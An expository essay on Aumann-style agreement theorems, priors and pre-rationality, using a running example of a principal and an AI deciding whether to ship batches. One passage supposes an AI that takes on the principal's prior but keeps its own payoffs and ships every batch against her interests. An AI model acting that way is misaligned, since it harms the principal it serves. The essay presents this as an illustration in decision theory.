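Frongillo and colleagues' results also cover other measures of distance, which is important for rare events. If Alice gives a catastrophe a probability of one in ten billion and Bob gives it one in a hundred, their estimates differ by less than 0.01, so they agree closely by squared distance. But Bob's figure is a hundred million times Alice's, and they would presumably take very different precautions. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, this is a large disagreement.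 Frongillo and colleagues proved versions of their own theorem, and of Aaronson's result on how long agreement takes, that use this divergence.

### How long the conversation has to be

Reaching agreement could take a finite number of steps and still take longer than a lifetime. Aaronson found that this is not a fundamental reason why honest and rational people can go on disagreeing, although he had expected it to be when he began working on the question.

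Aaronson asked how many messages it takes until two agents' estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. If they announce their estimates in turn, 1/(δε²) messages are always enough. They need at most 1,000 messages to be within 0.1 of each other with 90% probability, and at most 64 to be within 0.25 with 75% probability. He remarks that the world would be very different if any two people could get even that close on global warming after an hour's conversation.

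The bound does not depend on how many states there are or how much each agent knows, because the proof tracks the average of the speaker's squared estimate over all states, weighted by the prior.

1. When Alice announces an estimate a, Bob's new estimate b takes it into account. Averaged over everything Bob might know, b equals a. This is the result of Hanson's about unpredictable disagreement.
2. It follows that the average of b² exceeds the average of a² by exactly the average of (b − a)².
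3. If a and b still differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, the average of (b − a)² is more than δε².
4. So every message that fails to produce agreement raises the average square by more than δε². An estimate between 0 and 1 can't have an average square above 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

In the batch example with two tests, the average square is 0.511 for the AI's first estimate and 0.547 for the principal's reply. The increase of about 0.036 is the mean squared gap between the two estimates. The average square cannot exceed 1 even in a problem with a billion states, so the limit on the number of messages is the same.

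An exact estimate can have endlessly many decimal places, so Aaronson also considered agents who say only "high", "low" or "medium", which takes two bits. Each agent chooses a word by comparing its own estimate with that of an imaginary outsider who shares the agents' prior and hears the whole conversation but has no other evidence. In the batch example, the outsider starts at 0.6, so the AI would say "high" after a pass and "low" after a fail, and the principal would learn as much as from the exact number. The number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), although the constant in Aaronson's proof is about 3,000, which he did not try to reduce.

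Announcing estimates isn't always the quickest way to agree. Aaronson constructed a case in which each fact one agent reveals makes another fact held by the other agent relevant, so the gap between their estimates closes and reopens at every step. Announcing estimates then takes almost 1/ε² messages to agree to within ε. If the agents instead make each successive fact a little less reliable, so that the conversation gradually fades out, one short message from each is enough. The best lower bound he could prove for all methods is only of the order of log(1/ε), far below his upper bound.

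Agreement takes few bits here partly because the agents aren't trying to find the right answer. Even approximating a typical function of their combined knowledge would take about as many bits as each of them holds. Under the rectangle substitutes condition, agreement also brings accuracy. Frongillo and colleagues calculated that Aaronson's two-bit method then reduces the mean squared distance from the pooled estimate to ε using a number of bits proportional to 1/ε³.

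Aaronson's bound also relies on the shared prior describing the world, because the probability 1 − δ is measured by that prior. He could not prove that the agents would agree quickly if the real state is one they both consider very unlikely. He showed only that, as he puts it, both enter the conversation expecting to agree.

### The cost of working out what to say

A short conversation is of little use if each message takes years to calculate. If a state consists of n yes-or-no facts, there are up to 2ⁿ states, and a Bayesian has to weigh all of them. Aaronson treated calculation time as a separate problem from the length of the conversation.

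He assumed that the agents can work out the quantity of interest in any given state, and that they can draw random samples of the states either agent would consider possible, given what that agent knew before the conversation. Each agent estimates their own posterior from samples, and uses samples within samples to work out what the other would have said in each state. With exact announcements, a tiny error can change which message an agent sends. He therefore has the agents add a little random noise to their messages, which hides small errors and still lets them agree within about 2/(δε²) messages.

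Aaronson judged success by imagining a referee with unlimited computing power who knows everything the agents know and reads the whole conversation. The agents succeed if the referee can hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians. The number of samples they need does not depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even with ε and δ both at 1/2, a very loose standard of agreement, the procedure takes more than 2^36,864 steps. Aaronson conceded that this was impractical, but he expected better methods to reduce the number. He also pointed out that real agents, unlike his, can probably take earlier messages into account when they sample.

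He concluded that neither conversation length nor computation is a fundamental barrier to agreement, and that we must look to differing priors to explain persistent disagreement. His proof supports the claim about conversation length well. On computation, he showed only that the amount needed does not grow with the size of the problem, and the amount he found is far more than any machine could perform.

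### Bayesian wannabes

*For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003) is about agents who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the calculations, so their estimates contain errors. Hanson showed that if two of these "wannabes" agree that their estimates pass certain easily computed consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a fact only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

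As a simplified case, suppose the principal and the AI have finished talking, their estimates are common knowledge, and hers is still 0.7 while the AI's is 0.9. By the averaging step in Aumann's proof, a perfect Bayesian with their prior would have a single estimate, m, for the whole set of states that they commonly know to be possible. Over that set, her average error is 0.7 − m and the AI's is 0.9 − m. Neither of them can calculate m, but their errors differ by 0.2 whatever m is. So if she thinks she is right on average, she has to think the AI is 0.2 too high on average, and if the AI thinks it is right on average, it has to think she is 0.2 too low.

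The average error is taken over all the possible states, so it does not depend on which one is true, and further tests on this particular batch have no bearing on it. Hanson inferred that disagreements of this kind are not fundamentally about information. The principal and the AI are arguing about which of them reasons worse, though they may believe they are arguing about the goods.

Aaronson noted that the result does not supply a method for two wannabes who agree about all such averages to agree about the fact itself. The result does indicate that a record of how often each of them has been too high or too low would help, because it bears directly on average errors.

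### Using track records instead of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of agreement on records of this kind. Its motivating example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. There is no reason to assume that the two share a prior or that either can do Bayesian calculations.

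In this setting, a new case arrives every day. The AI and the human each see something about it, then take turns stating predictions until they are within ε of each other. They then learn the outcome. The two don't need a common prior, but each has to be *calibrated*, meaning that their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If the AI gives many cases a 0.8 probability of turning out good, about 80% of them should.

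Ordinary calibration isn't quite enough, so Collina and colleagues define *conversation calibration*. Across all the days when the conversation reached, say, the third round and the AI answered the principal's 0.6 with 0.8, about 80% of the batches should be good. The same should hold for every other round and pair of numbers. The formal version groups the other party's numbers into narrow ranges and allows small errors. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, but meeting it is much less demanding than being such a Bayesian, because it involves only the latest two numbers and not everything said before them.

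If both parties meet the condition and there have been enough days, they agree within 2/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. This is Aaronson's bound apart from the factor of 2, and the argument resembles his. If most predictions in a round are within ε of the previous ones, most conversations end there. Otherwise, the squared error falls, because the new predictions are calibrated even given the old ones. It can't fall below zero, which limits how many times this can happen. Aaronson's proof tracks a quantity averaged over the agents' shared prior, whereas this one tracks errors measured against real outcomes, so its guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's prior being right.

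By the same argument, talking also improves the predictions. If at least a fraction δ of conversations reach round k, the average squared error at that round is at least kδε²/2 lower than that of either party's first predictions.

The method that Collina and colleagues give for meeting the condition needs on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases. That is about a billion with both parameters at 0.1, and about 260,000 with both at 1/4, each multiplied by an unspecified constant. These are worst-case figures that hold even if an adversary chooses the cases, and ordinary batches of goods may require far fewer. Still, a firm with a few thousand batches could not rely on the theorem.

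Collina and colleagues provide an efficient procedure that turns any predictive model into one that meets the condition, whoever it is talking to. This procedure can be applied to the AI but not to the principal. If she overreacts whenever the AI sounds confident, she doesn't meet her half of the condition, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Several variants change what the parties exchange, or how many of them there are:

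- **Several quantities at once.** If the parties predict d numbers instead of one, the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to d.
- **Actions instead of numbers.** The principal and the AI can simply say "ship" or "hold", each choosing what seems best by her payoffs. They count as agreeing when each thinks that the other's choice is at most ε worse than their own. This takes about 1/(εδ) rounds, however many quantities the decision depends on. With both parameters at 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000 or 2,000.
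- **More than two parties.** With n parties, the bound is 2n/(ε²δ) rounds. One party has to be calibrated with respect to each of the others, who need to be calibrated only with respect to that one.

If Bayesians share a correct prior, similar bounds hold for a single conversation, without the need for many days of them. Collina and colleagues suggest that their framework might explain why language models that debate a question over several rounds tend to converge and become more accurate. This remains a conjecture, since such models exchange text and nobody has required them to be calibrated in this sense.

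Calibration would expose some errors that a shared prior conceals. In the earlier case where the principal and the AI shared a far too optimistic prior, their records would soon show that only half of the batches they put at 0.931 were good. But calibration does not solve the problem of the gloves. Both parties say 0.5 every day and half the batches are good, so both are perfectly calibrated. They learn nothing from each other because they agree immediately, without the rounds of disagreement that produce the improvement Collina and colleagues guarantee.

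*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends their work and addresses this problem of combining what the parties know. It adds conditions on how the parties learn, and Bayesian reasoners satisfy all of them. The communication its protocols require does not grow with the dimension of the data.

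## Hanson's argument that rational agents should share a prior

Aaronson's work left differing priors as the main explanation for lasting disagreement between honest people. The theorems so far don't settle whether rational people can have different priors, because each either assumes something close to a common prior or doesn't use priors. Hanson has argued that they usually cannot, first by examining the standards people apply to one another and later by asking where priors come from.

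### Two witnesses

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, use an example to explain why an opinion is itself evidence. John and Mary hear a noise, go to separate windows and see the same car speeding away. John's first impression is of an old tan Ford, and Mary's is of a newer brown Chevy. If Mary thinks John is honest and would have reached her conclusion had he seen what she saw, she can infer from his answer that he saw something she missed. She has no reason to prefer her own glimpse just because it was hers. She might prefer it if she has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, but then John should prefer hers too. If neither knows who sees better, they can also pool what they know about that, such as which of them wears glasses.

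Cowen and Hanson think the argument also covers people who reason imperfectly. A first impression depends partly on mood and on which thoughts came to mind first. John can treat Mary's opinion as the product of a different frame of mind, and he will usually do better by averaging over several frames of mind than by trusting the one he happened to be in. The argument also doesn't require every part of a person's mind to be rational. A company with many irrational employees can still issue sensible statements if its chief executive treats their reports as data and corrects for their biases. Two people who treat their own impressions this way should not agree to disagree either.

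### Foreseeing a disagreement

When the principal and the AI each had a test, her possible replies averaged out to the AI's own estimate. Hanson describes a more public version of this result on Overcoming Bias, where he asks whether people can "foresee to disagree". In his example, Mary estimates the car's age and predicts John's later estimate. She tells him whether she expects his estimate to be higher or lower than her current one, and he takes this into account. If they share a prior, she can't still expect his estimate to be higher or lower than hers after he has done so.

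A short proof shows why. Let X be the car's age, let a be Mary's present estimate of X, and let b be John's later estimate. Suppose Mary sometimes warns John that his estimate will still be too low, and does so only when she expects b to be below a even after he has heard the warning.

1. Over all the states in which she gives this warning, the average of a equals the average of X, because a is her best estimate in each of them.
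2. Over the same states, the average of b also equals the average of X, because John has heard the warning and uses the same prior.
3. The averages of a and b are therefore equal. But if Mary expects b to be below a in every one of these states, the average of b must be lower. This is a contradiction, so she never has occasion to give the warning.

The second step fails without a common prior. Suppose the principal who starts at 0.6 and the AI that starts at 0.1 both see the test result. A pass would put her at 0.931 and the AI at 0.5, and a fail would put her at 0.143 and the AI at about 0.012. She can tell the AI beforehand that its probability will be lower than hers either way. The AI can agree with that forecast, and neither has any reason to change their probability.

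People routinely foresee disagreements. If John says that a car is six years old and Mary says three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will be above three. Cowen and Hanson report that people do the same in laboratory experiments. On this evidence, people either have different priors or fail to use what others tell them.

### Are people honest when they disagree?

Cowen and Hanson ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others, without trying to settle which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break those standards, so a person can disagree dishonestly in this sense while sincerely believing what they say.

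They reject two simpler explanations for disagreement. Lying can't account for much of it, because most people feel that they believe most of what they say in an argument. Ignorance of the theory can't either, because people who learn about it go on disagreeing as before. That leaves differing priors. People are unlikely to inherit a separate opinion on every subject, since they can form detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA. But one inherited belief could be enough. If each person starts out believing that he reasons better than others, chance differences in mood or in how a subject first came up will give people different impressions, and each will see little reason to yield.

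Cowen and Hanson cite surveys in support. In one, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. The second survey is better evidence, because half of a profession can't be among its ten leading figures, whereas most members of a group can be better than its average if a few are very bad.

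People also object to such beliefs in others. They criticise a judge who hears a case he has an interest in, a school administrator who favours his own son for an award, and a manager who picks himself to give an important sales presentation. The usual complaint is that these people sincerely believe what suits them without good enough reason. Cowen and Hanson take this as a sign that most people reject priors that favour the person who holds them, even though most people rely on such priors themselves.

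They say these priors violate a principle they call *indexical independence*. The chance that John is right may depend on his eyesight, his education and his experience with cars, but once all such facts are given, adding "and I am John" should not change it. John believes that he reasons better than Mary, but accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have believed that Mary reasons better. Mary accepts the same description, so their views are consistent, but they still don't have a common prior in Aumann's sense.

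Cowen and Hanson claim that hardly anyone is *meta-rational*, that is, an honest truth-seeker who follows the theory of disagreement and has no self-favouring prior. If a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and each person has C conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other, there should be about f²CN/2 pairs who no longer disagree dishonestly. With two billion people, a hundred conversations each and one meta-rational person in ten thousand, the formula gives a thousand pairs. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from possible cases among cult members and fans.

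Their calculation is good evidence that a large fraction of people can't be meta-rational, but poor evidence against a small fraction. If one person in a hundred were meta-rational, there would be ten million meta-rational pairs among two billion people, and somebody would surely have noticed. But a thousand pairs would be only one person in a million, and two economists would not expect to have met any of them.

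Nobody can agree with everyone, since other people disagree among themselves, and there are many ways to define a middle position. Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion, or an inability to state the arguments for one's own view, and disagreeing only with people who show more of these signs than you do. They admit that self-deceivers will pick whichever signs count against their opponents, and they offer no general method.

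### The dispute over common priors

Someone could give up every self-favouring prior and still maintain that other differences between priors are reasonable. Aumann disagreed, writing in 1998 that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in Lederman's 2014 paper *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*). His view is attractive when applied to jurors. It would be disturbing if two jurors who had heard the same evidence reached different verdicts because of personal traits unrelated to the crime.

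Cowen and Hanson add an argument about one person over time. Most people accept that someone's beliefs at noon and a minute later should come from the same prior, because otherwise she would not be updating by Bayes' rule. If her earlier and later selves should share a prior because one caused the other, then parents and children should share one too, and all humans should have the prior of their common ancestor. Few would go that far. Most let priors differ from conception onwards, but then they need a reason to draw the line there.

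Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists treat probabilities differently from tastes. In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, each decision maker has her own utilities and her own probabilities. Economists let utilities vary from person to person, but they have nearly always assumed common priors. Lederman reports that Morris also thought the strongest argument against this assumption might be that it rules out public disagreement, which seems common among rational people. Cowen and Hanson start from the same observation but fault the people who disagree instead of the assumption, and the observation alone doesn't show which conclusion is right.

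An agent's choices don't identify its prior, because expected utility depends only on each probability multiplied by its payoff. Suppose an AI has a prior of 0.1 for a good batch, and its payoffs from shipping are 6 for a good batch and −8/9 for a bad one. Before the test, its expected payoff from shipping is 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 8/9 = −0.2, the same as the principal's. It holds without a test result, ships after a pass and holds after a fail, as the principal would. Someone who saw only its choices could not tell that its prior and payoffs differ from hers.

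One could describe all agents as having a common prior and put every difference between them into their payoffs. Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that one could equally well do the opposite. He doesn't think we are free to trade differences in priors for differences in payoffs, because we usually mean different things when we call an event unlikely and when we say that we don't care much about it.

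Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, raised the more basic objection that the prior may not refer to anything. The model may be only a convenient way to write down what agents now believe about the world and about one another's beliefs. In that case nobody ever held the prior, and Gul found an assumption about it impossible to interpret. Alternatively, the prior may be a belief that the agents held at an earlier stage. Gul called this interpretation "distinctively non-Bayesian" and found the common prior assumption problematic under it too.

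Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, tried to give the assumption a meaning even when there was no earlier stage. Present beliefs provide some evidence about priors. For example, if it is common knowledge that two agents each expect to gain from a bet against the other, their beliefs can't have come from a common prior. Gul's objection also seems weaker for a simple AI whose maker writes a prior into it before it sees any data, since that AI does have its prior at an earlier stage.

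Lederman makes another point that matters even if Aumann is right. The idea that people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs supports the claim that rational people have a common prior, but it doesn't show that they know they have one. Aumann's theorem requires that they know this.

A change to the batch example shows the difference. Suppose the AI has the principal's prior whenever its test passes. If the test fails, a fault gives it a different prior, under which 90% of good batches fail the test and 90% of bad ones pass. The AI then announces 0.931 after either result. The principal knows about the fault, so she learns nothing from the announcement and stays at 0.6. If the test passed, the two have the same prior, have updated correctly and know each other's posteriors, yet they openly disagree. To learn anything from the AI's report, she would have to know which prior it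 has.

Disagreement would still be constrained if we gave up the assumption of common priors. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* rejects the idea that "anything can happen" without it, and looks for results that still hold when priors differ.

### Priors and their origins

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) tries to argue for common priors without simply asserting that differences in belief should come from differences in information. He starts from the fact that priors have causes. If you found out that you firmly believe fleas can sing because an experimenter had altered your brain to give you odd beliefs, you would probably think it irrational to keep the belief. You might also think it irrational to be more optimistic than your sister only because you inherited different genes.

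Standard models don't allow this kind of reasoning. Each agent's prior is the same in every state, so nobody can be uncertain about who has which prior or about how likely she was to have a different one. Hanson therefore replaces each ordinary state ω with extended states (ω, p), where p = (p₁, p₂, …, p_N) lists the priors of the N agents. In the batch example, if we ignore the test and each agent's prior for "good" is either 0.6 or 0.1, there are eight extended states, because the batch has two possible conditions and there are four ways to assign the priors to the principal and the AI.

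An agent's *pre-prior*, q_i, assigns probabilities to the extended states. It represents what the agent would have believed before anyone had received a prior, including how priors arise and whether they are connected with the facts. No one need ever have held such beliefs, and Hanson does not assume that different agents have the same pre-prior. He requires only that each agent's prior and pre-prior fit together. For every ordinary event E,

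q_i(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = p_i(E).

Under the *pre-rationality* condition, an agent that updates its pre-prior on which priors everyone received should end up with the prior it received itself.

For the batch, the condition fixes these probabilities:

| Principal's prior for "good" | AI's prior for "good" | Principal's pre-prior for "good", given both priors | AI's pre-prior for "good", given both priors |
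|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The values in the third column depend on the principal's prior and not on the AI's. By her pre-prior, a batch is more likely to be good in cases where she received the higher prior, so she must believe that her prior *tracks truth*. Once she knows her own prior, she learns nothing more about the goods from the AI's. The fourth column shows that the AI must believe the same about its own prior.

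The general proof is equally short. The right side of the condition contains p_i but no other agent's prior. Knowing the other priors therefore makes no difference to the probability of E once p_i is known, and averaging over them gives

q_i(E | p_i) = p_i(E).

Someone who does not know her own prior can still learn from other agents' priors. Suppose the principal thinks that she was equally likely to receive a prior of 0.6 or 0.1 for "good", and that the AI had an 80% chance of receiving the same prior as she did. If she knew only that the AI had received 0.6, she would give "good" a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If she knew only that it had received 0.1, she would give it 0.2. The AI's prior matters to her only because it is evidence about her own, so once she learns that hers is 0.6, she assigns 0.6 whatever the AI received.

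Now suppose that the principal received 0.6 and the AI 0.1, and that she thinks the batch would have been just as likely to be good if their priors had been swapped. According to the table, the probability that the batch is good would then be 0.1 instead of 0.6, so she violates the condition. She can satisfy it only if the two priors are equal or she stops believing that swapping them would have made no difference.

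Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where one really was more likely, and that the other's prior has no such connection with the universe except through his own prior. Neither can then explain the difference between their priors by ordinary genetic inheritance, because genes do not vary between people according to the size of the universe.

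Culture does little to justify different priors either. Children may learn different attitudes from adults, but standard accounts of cultural transmission give little reason to think that some children are much better at picking up the true ones. If a child extracts more information from what she sees, the model should treat this as a difference in information rather than in priors.

Hanson adds background information B to both sides of the condition, so that it becomes q_i(E | p₁, …, p_N, B) = p_i(E | B). This answers the objection that nobody could have known about genetics before having any beliefs, because an agent can apply the condition using what it has since learned about how priors arise.

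The result allows priors to differ, but only between agents who also disagree about where their priors came from. Hanson thinks people mostly agree that they all got their priors from nature in the same way, so he doubts that rational differences in priors can explain much human disagreement. The mathematics is simple and correct, so the argument depends on whether pre-rationality is a reasonable demand.

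### The programmer's coin

Hanson's paper has no fully worked case, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, posted one on the forum LessWrong in November 2009. A programmer is building an AI that will have a prior only about a future coin toss. The programmer tosses another coin to choose the prior. If it lands heads, the AI gets an "optimistic" prior of 0.6 for heads on the later toss, and if it lands tails, a "pessimistic" prior of 0.4. The two tosses are independent, and the programmer tells the AI so.

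Suppose the AI wakes up with the optimistic prior. It believes the programmer's account, so its pre-prior gives heads on the later toss a probability of 0.6 whichever way the programmer's coin landed. Pre-rationality requires this probability to be 0.6 given the optimistic prior and 0.4 given the pessimistic one, so the AI's pre-prior meets the first requirement but fails the second. No other pre-prior that treats the tosses as independent can meet both, because it must give heads on the later toss the same probability in each case.

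If the programmer's coin is fair, only these joint probabilities satisfy the condition:

| Programmer's coin | Later toss heads | Later toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, so the AI gets 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tails, so the AI gets 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

If the coins were independent, every cell would be 0.25. To be pre-rational, the AI would have to believe that one coin helps predict the other, contrary to everything it knows about them. This case has only one agent, so the pre-rationality condition can fail even when there is no one to disagree with.

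Hanson replied in the comments on the post that an agent that breaks a rationality constraint should try to return to where it would have been without the mistake. If its pre-prior is reasonable, it should treat the name of the prior it received as just a label and change the prior to whatever the condition prescribes. Dai answered that this would leave the optimistic AI's prior unchanged, because its pre-prior already assigns 0.6 to heads given the optimistic label. The AI violates the condition only for the pessimistic prior, which it never received.

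Hanson's advice works if the AI can find a pre-prior that does not depend on its assigned prior. If that pre-prior gave heads a probability of 0.5, both the optimistic and the pessimistic version would move to 0.5. But this AI's only opinion about the later toss is the one the programmer gave it. The optimistic version will therefore conclude that any version should assign heads 0.6, and the pessimistic version will conclude that any version should assign it 0.4. Each can then make its own beliefs consistent without moving closer to the other. Hanson's condition relates an agent's prior to its pre-prior, so an agent that inherits a bias in both can satisfy the condition and keep the bias.

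Dai tentatively suggested another way out. The optimistic AI can reason that the pessimistic AI it might have been is its mirror image, so if it moves to 0.5, its counterpart would do the same for the same reason. The symmetry does not support any other number. The optimistic AI might even consider this an improvement. Judged by its own probability of 0.6, the two versions' estimates are initially off by 0 and 0.2, so the squared errors add up to 0.04. If both move to 0.5, the total falls to 0.02. But the AI makes its own estimate worse to improve one that only its counterpart would have held, so it must care about the accuracy of a version of itself that does not exist. The argument also depends on the two versions being almost perfectly symmetrical.

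### A sensible maker and a superstitious one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected with a case in which the two possible AIs are not symmetrical. A lottery gives away kits for building AIs, and each ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Riana, who is sensible, wins a kit and builds an AI that assigns every ticket this chance. If the draw had gone differently, Sally would have won the kit. Sally is superstitious and thinks her tickets are especially lucky, and her AI would have assigned her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance.

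To be pre-rational, Riana's AI would have to believe that Sally's next ticket really would have had a 1 in 10 chance if Sally had won the kit. Yudkowsky thought it much more reasonable for Riana's AI to regard the other AI as mistaken. He likewise said that he would probably have had many worse beliefs if he had been born in the Dark Ages, but he saw no reason to give those beliefs any weight now.

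Hanson conceded that someone who reasonably thinks "if a crazy person had programmed me, I would have crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational by his definition. He said his main aim was to show that a group of people who are not crazy, and who commonly believe this of one another, do not agree to disagree. If an agent can fail the condition by reasoning well about a bad maker it might have had, the condition can't be a requirement on every rational agent. It could still apply among people who regard one another's origins as equally sound, but they need another way to decide who belongs to that group. Dai made the related point that calling both AIs in the lottery case non-pre-rational misses the difference between Riana's AI and Sally's.

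### What the condition asks an agent to do

The alignment researcher Abram Demski returned to the disagreement between Hanson and Dai in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (2018). He thought Dai had taken the condition to mean that an agent must consider its maker rational. Demski instead reads Hanson as saying that once people know that chance made one of them more optimistic than the other, they should correct for it, perhaps by moving towards the average for their species. They are then pre-rational with respect to whatever influences remain.

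Demski shared Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the AI in the coin case, even though its beliefs break no law of probability. But he agreed with Dai that Hanson had not explained how an agent should correct itself. He imagined a robot whose beliefs are occasionally changed by cosmic rays. Its designer can give it probabilities under which evidence of a hit is ordinary information and a reason to repair the damage. The AI in the coin case has no such reason to correct itself, because its prior gives it no grounds for distrusting that prior.

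Demski also questioned why a condition on pre-priors should matter to agents that do not have any. An ordinary agent already knows its prior and never uses a pre-prior to make decisions. He thought that interpreting the pre-prior as the agent's beliefs about how things might have been would raise further problems about counterfactual reasoning.

Hanson replied that he had only proposed one more constraint on rational belief, and that a complete method for becoming rational from any starting point was too much to ask. Demski partly accepted this, since John Nash did not have to explain how players reach an equilibrium when he first defined one. But Demski would count it against the condition if nobody can ever explain how an agent becomes pre-rational.

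Readers of the post argued about whether it makes sense to move to an average. One imagined that each person's prior for some proposition is a die roll divided by ten, so the priors range from 0.1 to 0.6 and average 0.35. Replacing each person's prior with this average lowers the expected squared error by about 0.029 whatever the true frequency is, because it removes the random scatter. But it doesn't correct any error that all the priors share. If the true frequency is 0.9, everyone who moves to 0.35 is still far too low. Moving can also make some people less accurate. If the true frequency is 0.1, a person who rolled a one was exactly right before she moved.

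### When a maker chooses the prior

People can usually only guess at the origins of their priors, but an AI may be able to find out exactly who chose its prior and why. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, an entry on LessWrong, describes an AI with an optimism setting from −100 to +100, which a drunk programmer chose by hitting keys at random. The AI learns well enough to predict whatever it has data about, but the setting still affects its views on everything else. This AI has good reason to distrust its prior, but zero isn't necessarily the right setting, because the middle of the programmer's scale may not correspond to an accurate prior.

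The case is different if the maker had evidence. Suppose the maker gave the AI a prior of 0.1 for good batches because only a tenth of several thousand earlier batches were good, while the principal's 0.6 comes from a cheerful temperament. The AI can reasonably believe that it would have received a higher prior if more of those batches had been good, so its prior does track truth. To be pre-rational, the principal would have to believe that the AI's prior provides no information about the goods beyond what her own does, although she knows about the records. So she is the one who should change her probability. In Hanson's terms, the records are information that she lacked, and the AI's "prior" already includes it.

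A maker might instead copy the principal's prior into the AI, so that the two share a prior by design. This does not always make them pre-rational. If the principal could have started at 0.1 instead of 0.6, the AI would have started at 0.1 too, and the condition requires both to believe that good batches would then have been rarer. That belief is plausible if her prior came from long experience with such goods. If the prior came from her temperament, the AI's prior is as arbitrary as hers, and both violate the condition. Copying her prior removes one source of disagreement, but Hanson's reason for distrusting arbitrary priors applies equally to both.

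The condition also leaves open which prior two agents should share. Suppose both agents' pre-priors assign probability 0.6 to "good" and probability 1 to both agents receiving a prior of 0.6. They satisfy the condition even if only one batch in ten is good, so they can still suffer the losses that a wrong shared prior can cause.

Dai asked why the same reasoning should not apply to values. An agent's genes or its maker also determined what it wants, so perhaps all rational agents should have the same utilities. He considered this a reason to doubt pre-rationality. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world and should not change when only the agent changes, whereas values are about the agent and may well change with it. Demski found the line between beliefs and values "somewhat fuzzy", but he too thought it unreasonable to average values as one might average beliefs.

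An AI can do harm if it revises its prior but not its values. The AI with a prior of 0.1 and payoffs of 6 and −8/9 made the same choices as the principal. If it adopted her prior of 0.6 and kept its own payoffs, its expected payoff from shipping a batch that had failed the test would be 0.143 × 6 − 0.857 × 8/9, or about 0.1. It would then ship every batch, even though it agreed with her about every probability.

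## When a shared prior makes delegation rational

An AI that adopted the principal's prior but kept its own payoffs shipped every batch. Suppose instead that the AI shares both her prior and her payoffs, updates correctly, and knows the test result as well as everything she knows. She then expects to do at least as well by delegating any decision to the AI as by making it herself. The proof comes from the older question of whether a single person could ever do better by refusing free information.

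### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed a puzzle about two gamblers betting on a horse. One knows only that the champion jockey will ride it, and the other knows that and much more. If a probability is just a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, both gamblers have the right probability for their evidence. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the probability based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 answer. Good proved that an agent who maximises expected payoff never expects to lose by making a free observation before she chooses.

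Let f(j, k) be the payoff from action j in the states where the observation has result k, weighted by the prior probabilities of those states. An agent who looks first can pick the best action for each result. An agent who doesn't look has to pick one action for all of them. Good's theorem is the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

with the first agent on the left and the second on the right. It holds because someone who looks can still take the same action whatever she sees. For the batch, the values of f are:

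| Test result | Ship | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.54 × 1 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.46 | 0 |
| Fail | 0.06 × 1 − 0.36 × 2 = −0.66 | 0 |
| Both results | −0.20 | 0 |

Without the test, the principal chooses between the two totals in the bottom row and holds, which is worth 0. With the test, she takes the better entry in each of the rows above, which gives 0.46 + 0 = 0.46.

If the AI sees the test result instead of her, and has her prior and payoffs, it takes the same actions she would have taken, so delegating to it is also worth 0.46 per batch. She needs to be sure that the AI meets these conditions, but she doesn't need to see the result, understand the test or hear the AI's opinion.

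She gains only if some test result would change the decision. A test that passed 55% of good batches and failed 55% of bad ones would raise her probability to about 0.647 after a pass, which is still below 2/3, so the AI would hold every batch, as she does, and delegation would be worth 0. The gain also assumes that the observation is free. If each test cost more than 0.46, she would do better to hold every batch untested.

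Before Good, Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who gave two arguments in 1931. In one, she assumed that the agent's probabilities match the real frequencies, and showed that more evidence never reduces what the agent actually gains over a series of bets. In the other, without this assumption, she could show only that more evidence never reduces what the agent expects to gain. The 0.46 is likewise only an expected gain unless the shared prior is accurate.

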